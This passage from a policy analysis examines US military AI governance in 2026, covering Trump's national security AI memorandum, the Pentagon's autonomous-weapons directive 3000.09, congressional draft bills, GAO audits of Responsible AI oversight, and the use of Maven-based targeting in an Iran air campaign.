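Supporters and critics of the memorandum mostly agree on what it contains but disagree about what it will lead to. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is learning to manage a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen praises the decision to make assurance a contract term. He reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to test a system before deploying it, monitor it while it runs and be able to cut it off "the moment it goes wrong". He does not think the memorandum settles who decides what a model may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to write the main provisions into law.

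Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy under President Biden, found "more continuity than change". Both administrations made commanders responsible for how they use AI, which he thinks is the right approach. His doubts are more about the people carrying out the policy than about its text. He argues that a system of human accountability works only if those in charge respect checks and balances, and he is not convinced that this White House does.

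Trump's memorandum replaced one that Biden issued in October 2024, which came with a separate framework. That framework prohibited certain uses of AI, named high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum has nothing like it. The White House called the Biden memorandum a set of "ideological mandates" and said it had also made the government dependent on single suppliers.

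EPIC is right about the published text. It forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but none of these prohibitions concerns lethal force or escalation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* still describes the memorandum as more cautious than Trump's earlier orders, citing the surveillance ban and the power to end contracts. However, the power to end contracts restrains suppliers and does not limit what the armed forces can do.

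Nguyen's case is stronger on testing, since a list of banned uses would not catch a permitted system that works badly. But the agencies still had to build the testing process he describes. Unlike a ban, which applies from the day it is signed, a promise to test does little until there are tests, people to run them and officials willing to act on a bad result.

### When a model in service starts to fail

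Suppose a headquarters uses a language model on a classified network to help plan air strikes. A new version of the model underestimates how many civilians are near targets in crowded cities, but each answer looks plausible on its own.

Under an arrangement like Anthropic's, the company would probably not notice the error because it could not see the model's answers, and its usage limits did not cover bad advice. The planners, a Pentagon tester or an analyst at Palantir might spot it. The Pentagon could then respond quickly by stopping its use of the model or going back to the previous version. Anthropic would have to train a new model, which would take much longer.

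OpenAI's February terms would give the company a better chance. The model would run in the cloud, where OpenAI's filters and staff would monitor its use. If the company's engineers saw the pattern, they could add a filter, and by OpenAI's account they would not need permission. But filters designed to catch forbidden uses may well miss a wrong number in a permitted one. A hasty filter could also block good answers along with bad ones in the middle of a battle, which is the sort of interference the Pentagon feared from Anthropic.

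Under the no-disable rule the same people could notice the fault, but OpenAI's engineers would need the government's approval before they blocked or materially changed anything. Approval might take an hour if an official who understands the problem is available, but it could take days if nobody is sure who has the authority to give it. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a three-day delay would cover about a thousand targets.

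The rule does not stop a commander from switching the model off, so the delay matters mainly when the company finds the fault first. That could easily happen, because a developer has many other customers and may see the same fault in their work before any officer does. But the rule also protects the headquarters from a company that releases careless updates without notice, and in this example a new version caused the problem.

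A good reporting procedure would keep most of that protection and cause little delay. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and fixing malfunctions, but the term appears nowhere else in the published text. No clause requires a company to report a dangerous fault or sets a deadline for an official to respond. The governance policy and the risk strategy due in the autumn were the natural places to add both requirements.

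### Whether the buyers know enough

A buyer who takes control of a model away from its maker needs people who understand the model. Officials at all five agencies interviewed for the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) said they could not get enough of the data scientists, software engineers and other experts they needed to write requirements, compare bids and check whether a product still worked after delivery. The office, which is Congress's audit agency, studied 13 purchases in depth, four of them at the Pentagon, and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, and it ends before the Pentagon's big deals with the frontier companies.

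The programmes included Maven, the military's main one for targeting. Officials told the auditors that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. They learned that this left them unable to hold suppliers to account for the weekly deliveries the programme relied on. They are now adding performance requirements for the models before they award follow-on contracts.

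Other buyers in a hurry were also limited in what they could require. Disaster-relief officials used an existing contract to meet a deadline and found that its terms did not let them require tests after the award. The auditors also warned that agencies using "other transactions", the type of deal behind the 2025 frontier-model agreements, risk having less accountability and transparency than under an ordinary contract.

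The shortage may be getting worse. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, describes a purchasing workforce shrinking through retirements, buyouts and job cuts just as Hegseth asks it to use more discretion. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that lawmakers were also considering reducing the required testing that shows whether a contractor's product works as promised.

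None of the four agencies whose AI purchases GAO studied was systematically recording what it had learned from them, so later programmes benefited little from earlier mistakes. GAO recommended that each agency require such record-keeping, and all four agreed.

Buyers can refuse an offer when they know how to evaluate it. The Army turned down a supplier that wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year to license targeting software for its new infantry combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. Safety is much harder to judge than price. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, told the auditors that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

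## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that OpenAI's contract cites, requires much less human control than many people believe. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in 2012. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

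### What the directive requires of a weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon picks its own targets after someone switches it on, even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A missile sent after a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous. The same missile is autonomous if it is sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

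Both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive never defines "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained in 2018 that the word is flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun shooting down missiles at sea and a robot in a city street need different amounts of supervision. But it leaves reviewers without a fixed standard, so a programme office that wants less human involvement can argue that less is appropriate.

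The testing duties are more concrete and also apply to both kinds of weapon. The armed service developing the weapon must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The tests must give confidence that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. If the weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Later changes require more tests to make sure critical safety features still work.

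The directive sets no numerical standard for how reliable a weapon has to be. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Taking the mission into account is reasonable, because a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless, but the directive leaves "acceptable" undefined. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, now holds that post.

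### The human in the loop

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot, though American officials often talk as if one must. According to Good Morning America (2026), President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office drafted the 2023 revision, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional.

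Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile in a battle where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which nobody can then call back. It switches on its sensor, finds a target with computer vision and destroys it. Horowitz thinks this involves human judgement at two levels, just as launching today's radar-guided missiles does. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but the Pentagon has long opposed it because many guided weapons already in service would not meet that standard.

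The comparison works well for a missile that searches a small area of sky for a short time. It gets weaker as more time passes between the human decision and the strike, because the commander knows less about what the weapon will find. Horowitz admits that some cases are harder, such as a drone aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers. An autonomous tank would be harder still, because it could meet so many targets and situations. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier autonomy is to justify. The directive does not include that rule, so officials reviewing a weapon would have to apply it themselves.

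Horowitz complains that many people inside the Pentagon held back from useful work because they wrongly thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. The same belief can falsely reassure the public that these weapons are banned.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

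At the first stage, reviewers check that the weapon's design allows for human judgement, limits where and for how long it attacks, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. The requirements at the second stage include test results, trained operators, a finished legal review, and proof that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

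Research and prototypes need no senior review. But the directive counts any operational use, even of a prototype, as fielding, so the Pentagon cannot avoid the second stage by calling a drone it sends to war experimental.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment rather than people;
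- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment.

The exemption for bases and crewed ships covers the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the Navy has deployed since 1980. Its operator can switch it to automatic when missiles arrive faster than a person can track them. It has protected ships from Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

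The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and is easier to abuse. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". A robot dog carrying supplies could wander near an enemy tank formation and open fire to protect itself without senior approval. It would have to aim at the tanks and not at people, but tanks usually have people inside them.

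The 2023 version of the directive also exempts networked defences whose supervisor is elsewhere. Breaking Defense reads this as allowing such a weapon to keep firing when the network fails and nobody can see what it is doing. I doubt the exemption covers that case, because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in before it does unacceptable damage.

Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver the deputy secretary can grant for urgent military need among the directive's "significant loopholes". The waiver leaves the testing duties and the requirement of human judgement in place, but it removes the review in which officials would have checked whether the tests were adequate. The directive does not define urgent need. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board may separately be able to waive the testing rules.

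### A drone, a targeting model and a cyber agent

Suppose an attack drone carrying a company's model flies to an area and selects which armoured vehicle to hit on its own. The directive applies in full, so the drone needs testing and both stages of senior review. This is true even if a supervisor is watching and ready to abort the attack, because the drone is attacking rather than defending.

If an operator instead selects a particular formation of tanks, the drone is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026), Noah Tan shows how this distinction can quickly become unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The directive does not make clear whether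 the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones attack unlawfully.

Some drones can operate either semi-autonomously or autonomously. Tan cites the Altius, which is made by the defence company Anduril and can recognise and track targets by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The directive requires senior review of a weapon with an autonomous mode only if the Pentagon intends to use that mode. A drone can therefore enter service as semi-autonomous without that review, even if it already has the more dangerous capability. Commanders must get approval before they use that capability, but at that point the main safeguard is their own compliance.

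A language model that ranks targets for an officer, as Claude could do within Maven, is semi-autonomous if the software is part of a weapon system. The definition expressly includes identifying potential targets and prioritizing selected ones, provided that an operator decides which to attack. The testing duties then apply, but the senior review does not. If the software is not part of a weapon system, the directive doesn't apply. Maven proposes strikes but doesn't fire weapons, so it seems to fit better outside the directive.

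Either way, nobody has to show three senior officials how often the model ranks a school or a hospital as a target. An officer who approves the model's top suggestion with one tap also appears to have "selected" the target under the directive, which sets no minimum time for that decision.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should cover more software. They say a program that selects targets and sends weapons against them meets the directive's own test for an autonomous weapon, whether or not it runs inside a drone. They also urge the Pentagon to build such software faster. Their definition would cover a future version of Maven that launched strikes by itself, but not one that waited for an officer's approval, even if the officer gave the decision little thought.

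The directive excludes all "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into an enemy's power grid, choosing each computer to attack and each flaw to exploit with no human review of the individual steps. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that other policies governed cyber systems and that the Pentagon saw no need to add another, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

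That position was easier to defend before companies sold agents that could do this work. The rule could require two rounds of senior approval for a company's model to aim a small drone but none for it to cut the power to a city's hospitals, though those other policies may be strict.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

Apparently, no weapon went through senior review in the rule's first decade. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

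Since then the Pentagon has stopped answering the question, and no later count is public. In August 2023 a senior official said the process had started but the details were "not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on any particular weapon.

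The zero may mean that no weapon was autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or that any that did received waivers. If Horowitz is right that many officials thought such weapons were banned, some programmes may have stayed semi-autonomous to comply with the supposed ban. In that case the directive restrained the Pentagon mainly because people misunderstood it, and correcting the mistake, as he wants to do, would weaken the restraint. None of these explanations shows that the reviewers would reject a bad weapon.

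Congress should know more than the public about which autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to give Congress an annual list of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, exempted by waiver, placed under review or refused. The first list was due on 31 December 2025, and no copy appears to be public. The following year's act also requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA's entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

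Having to report waivers makes it harder to hide a habit of issuing them, but it doesn't stop any particular one. At the pace of the Iran campaign, US forces could strike about 10,000 targets in the 30 days before the notice is due. The reporting would also end if a revised directive dropped the senior review. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress about the revision once, and could then field the weapons the review had covered without any waivers to report.

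### The revision ordered in June 2026

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Annual reviews make sense for a rule about AI, since the 2023 text predates most of the agents that companies now sell. Critics object mainly to the haste and the likely direction of the changes.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and Marine combat veteran, objected in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead autonomous weapons to kill American troops, allied troops or civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy seeking that outcome could manipulate a "hastily fielded" system into attacking the wrong people.

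This is a military argument for caution, and it should matter even to officials who care little about arms control. In his letter, Gallego assumes that the update would loosen the rule. The memorandum gives grounds for that fear, because it calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. One of his questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software that only recommends targets, which the 2023 text may not cover. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that he also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's new drone organisation, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

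Tan wanted a more limited change. He thinks the directive's definitions are basically sound, but that the Pentagon should explain how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined. It should also explain how AI agents fit into the directive. Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military, describes "agentic warfare" in which agents "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions. The directive covers individual weapons, so it is unclear how it would apply to an agent that uses many weapons or shapes a commander's plan long before anyone fires.

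The deadline passed on 3 September, and as of early December no revised directive was public. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage review as current policy. The Pentagon may have missed the date or may have finished a text without releasing it. The law requires it to notify the defence committees of a change within 30 days, but not to notify the public. A looser directive would also test OpenAI's claim that its contract preserves the 2023 rules.

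Rewriting the directive would not solve the problem that most concerns Wood and Hamilton. Armed forces have good reason to retrain a model on fresh battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Under the 2023 text, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, but nobody has published a measure of "substantially". A strict reading could require a new review every few months, while a lenient one would let the weapon become very different from what the officials approved.

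Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review happens during development instead of starting at the end. This could catch problems earlier and more cheaply. However, companies would decide whether to take the advice, so the advisers could not replace an official with the power to refuse approval.

The Pentagon is preparing to field many more of these weapons, so a review that handled none in its first ten years may soon have to handle a great many. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating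 by 1 October 2027.

### The Senate's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would put much of the directive into law, which the Pentagon could not change alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's framework for autonomous weapons and military AI largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology rather than banning it.

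The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spelled out what a system needs before anyone can exercise that judgment. Operators must be able to supervise the system, to intervene or end an attack, and to take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The system must supply enough data for people to monitor it, and must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to maintain an incident repository with data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

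The repository may be the most useful of these. Catastrophic failures are rare, so near misses are often the only warning. GAO found that agencies were not systematically recording even the lessons of their purchases. The record of the system's "logic" will be harder to supply for a language model. Engineers can store the model's inputs and answers, but its explanation of an answer may not be the real reason for it. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from which the committee took substantial portions, would also let operators report an unreliable weapon "without fear of reprisal" and require regular tests of whether they can still identify targets without the machine.

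The original bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), is stricter than the directive in some respects. Review would start before prototyping, and each approval would expire after three years. The bill exempts cyber capabilities only if they are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal", so an agent built to attack a power grid might need review. It also extends review from weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities". That could cover a model that ranks targets, although the bill's exceptions still include systems that are not weapons.

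In other respects the bill is weaker than the directive. The directive requires three officials to agree before a weapon is fielded, while the bill has only the under secretary for research and engineering review it, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary's office also promotes new technology, and under the bill nobody else at that level could reject a weapon. The bill sorts weapons into two levels of "human judgment" according to how dangerous a failure would be, but it does not specify what a person must do differently at each level.

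Coons and Reed also allow an exception for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to determine that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and notify the defense committees. If any of those committees objected within 30 days, the exception would not apply. This is the only part of either text that would give Congress a say before the Pentagon used a particular weapon.

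On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version, which tells the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues. The Arms Control Association's July/August account called the Senate framework's path through the full Congress "uncertain". Both versions were still committee drafts then, and the directive was still a policy that the Pentagon could rewrite on its own.

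## An audit of oversight in practice

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons. The Pentagon also has broader, looser guidelines, called Responsible AI, for all its AI, including software that only recommends targets. In 2024 the Senate Armed Services Committee told GAO, Congress's audit agency, to review how the Pentagon was carrying out those guidelines and overseeing the work. GAO began the review in September 2024 and published it as *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026.

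### The six tenets

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, sent out a memo with six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice:

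- Governance means oversight and accountability, both across the Pentagon and inside each service and agency.
- Warfighter trust means training the users and testing the system, with "real-time monitoring" once it is in use.
- The product and acquisition lifecycle tenet asks for risk management from design through to retirement.
- Requirements validation means writing Responsible AI into the official statement of what a system must do.
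- The Responsible AI ecosystem means cooperation with universities, companies and allies.
- The workforce tenet asks the Pentagon to hire, train and keep people who understand all this.

A 2022 plan divided the tenets into 64 tasks and assigned each to an office. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo, "not a department instruction", and described them as something the Pentagon had "signaled that should be implemented", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An instruction is part of the Pentagon's formal rules and gives duties to named offices. A programme manager who ignores the tenets neglects what a former deputy secretary wanted, but doesn't break a rule as they would by ignoring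 an instruction.

A memo's force also depends on who issued it and when. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 is a memo too, but officials had good reason to treat it as an order because it came from the serving secretary and set deadlines. It directed the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with it. It also changed the meaning of the older phrase "Responsible AI." According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that the phrase means using models free from company limits on lawful military uses.

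### Ten officials, ten projects

Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the agencies for military intelligence, satellite imagery and defence against weapons of mass destruction. The projects included weapons and tools that recognise targets automatically, process surveillance data or help with tactical decisions. At least one used agentic AI.

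EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that every team had taken at least one step under the governance tenet, and that nine had set up an oversight body or begun to. Seven had taken steps towards oversight activities.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. A team building a new weapon ought to find risks, so this need not be alarming. The other four cases are harder to judge. Those projects may have been harmless or at an early stage, or nobody may have looked for risks.

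Four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. This is probably the most serious answer in the survey, because contractors build to the requirements and testers test against them. If the requirements don't cover monitoring or unintended behaviour, the contractor doesn't have to address either. GAO's earlier audit of purchases found that Maven's managers had learned this with their own suppliers.

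Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after it was fielded, and three did not know. Performance can drop after a model passes its tests, because the enemy changes tactics or a new version replaces the model. Directive 3000.09 makes monitoring a condition of fielding for autonomous weapons that need senior review. For a tool that only ranks targets, the tenets may be the only thing requiring it. Monitoring takes people and money, and an official on the project would normally know if somebody had planned for them, so "don't know" may mean that nobody had.

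Two of the written answers are directly relevant to company models. The Marine Corps said that the tools for applying Responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, where the models are used for the most sensitive work. The Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers also complained about opacity, but they meant that nobody can fully inspect so large a model. Some of what the Air Force wanted to know, by contrast, is information that a company has but does not share, and a buyer can demand it before signing a contract.

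### What ten answers can show

GAO warned that its sample cannot show how widespread these problems are. The Pentagon's AI office counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so the survey covered less than 3 per cent of them. GAO took one project from each organisation instead of drawing the ten projects at random, so the Space Force counted for as much as the Army. Even in a random sample, four answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

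The survey answers also predate Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, so they can't show whether that target made oversight worse. Officials filled in the survey in the summer of 2025, though GAO updated its descriptions of the projects to March 2026. Czyz added that some of the projects were in early stages, which makes a missing monitoring plan less worrying.

Other weaknesses of the survey probably made the projects look better than they were. The officials were describing their own projects to an auditor, and most people would rather report a safeguard than admit they lack one. The small sample is also enough to show that a problem exists. If the Pentagon had a reliable way of getting the tenets into requirements, GAO would have been very unlikely to find four projects out of ten without them.

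### A council that stopped meeting

The services and agencies do most of the work on Responsible AI themselves. The Pentagon has had a Responsible AI Working Council to coordinate them since May 2021. Officials told GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide project on managing AI risk.

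The council stopped meeting just as the Pentagon was bringing in the frontier companies' models. Officials from four organisations told GAO that they ran into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". Their examples are bureaucratic. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks from the 2022 plan. While designing its own oversight, the Air Force struggled to find out how others had set up theirs. The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

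The office behind the council is small. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026, or one person for every 126 known uses of AI. Nobody expects those three to check every project, since each service is supposed to have its own Responsible AI lead. But officials in the survey said they wanted more access to people who understand the guidelines, and the Pentagon planned to put some of those people in this office. Its staff also have a second job, as GAO describes the division's task as building trust through testing and monitoring while "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers".

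On 14 August 2025, the last day of GAO's survey, Deputy Secretary of Defence Steve Feinberg moved the whole AI office down a level. It had reported to the deputy secretary, and he placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts feared that the move would sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, its second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets it "move much more quickly". He may well be right about delivering software, but the effect on oversight looks worse, because officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the seven empty posts during the restructuring.

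GAO recommended that the AI office give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, which proves little after only eight days. But it has not said when it will do so, and it did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

The Pentagon has a mixed record of following GAO's earlier advice. After a GAO review in 2022, it set up a yearly check on whether its AI strategy needs updating, which satisfied GAO. But when GAO asked for a timeline for defining who belongs to the AI workforce, the Pentagon only partly agreed. It later planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money. In May 2026, GAO still listed its earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration as open, and it now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out.

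There is reason to doubt that agreement by email will lead to much. GAO's two recommendations amount to adding staff and holding committee meetings, and in a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth called it "unacceptable" that the Pentagon works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

### More to oversee and fewer people to test it

Meanwhile the Pentagon is building a much larger force of drones and robots. The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and train people. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that a team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.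 Both report directly to Hegseth.

Vincent later obtained a one-page memo, dated 30 November, with their deadlines. Guidance to the armed forces and instructions to the services on careers in robotics were due by 4 December 2026. The team is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by 31 December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command needs legislation before it can open in October 2027, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

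None of the deadlines Vincent reports concerns testing or weapons review, and the command's official mission is about building drones quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. Still, a single command could improve safety. Specialists who spend their careers with these machines should understand them better than the Patriot crews understood theirs in 2003. If instructed to, the command could also collect reports of failures from every service.

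The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The change doesn't alter any law or the technology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office is responsible for putting AI tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale", and that existing programmes will continue without interruption.

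The redesign of the office's website matters more than the name. The site used to list a range of senior officials and now lists two, Mapes and the head of the office, Cameron Stanley. DefenseScoop reported in August that Colonel Molly Solsbury had been appointed Maven's programme director. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury no longer holds the job and that several other senior posts are empty. If that is true, the Pentagon's main targeting software lost its director within about four months, in a year when its use was growing quickly.

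The office that tests weapons faces the sharpest cut. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the services buying a weapon would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The same request would multiply the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office a new duty to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against enemies who adapt.

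A GAO report found that earlier staff cuts at the test office have already let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. If testers have no time to record a weakness, a commander won't know to work around it, for example by keeping a drone away from towns.

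At the end of August, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending the public versions of the test reports. The Pentagon says the cuts to the test office will save money, while critics expect expensive mistakes. The services will keep testing their own weapons, but outsiders will find it harder to learn the results.

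Congress still gets its own reports. The law required the Pentagon to submit about 1,400 in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and staff now use AI to help write them. Michael says this has greatly reduced the time they take, according to Fortune (2026). Using AI makes sense for most of these reports, but someone who knows the system has to check a draft about how the military's AI has failed, and the Pentagon has left most of its Responsible AI posts empty.

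## Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The US air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. By most accounts, Central Command kept using the model inside Maven during the phase-out. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites earlier reports that the US military had never before used AI to select targets on such a scale. The campaign therefore shows how much protection human approval gives when fast software is used in a real war.

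### From sensor to strike

No public document shows exactly how Central Command set up Maven for this war. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, divides AI-assisted targeting into six stages, using a fictional and simplified war. Officials' and researchers' descriptions of Maven fit those stages fairly well.

1. Sensors and data: satellites, drones and intercepted signals feed a single map. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven's staff added new signals intelligence during the campaign. They also met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.
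2. Surveillance: computer-vision models search the images for objects and changes. Pentagon data published in 2024 had Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather Maven fell below 30 per cent. Newer models may do much better.
3. Identification: analysts work out what an object or building is, partly from databases of known sites. The language model comes in here, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security think tank. A model can summarise a thick file in seconds, but its summary may omit the one line that casts doubt on the target.
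4. Selection: the software ranks targets and proposes weapons. Under US doctrine, intelligence staff check the evidence, and planners and lawyers check that a strike would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves it.
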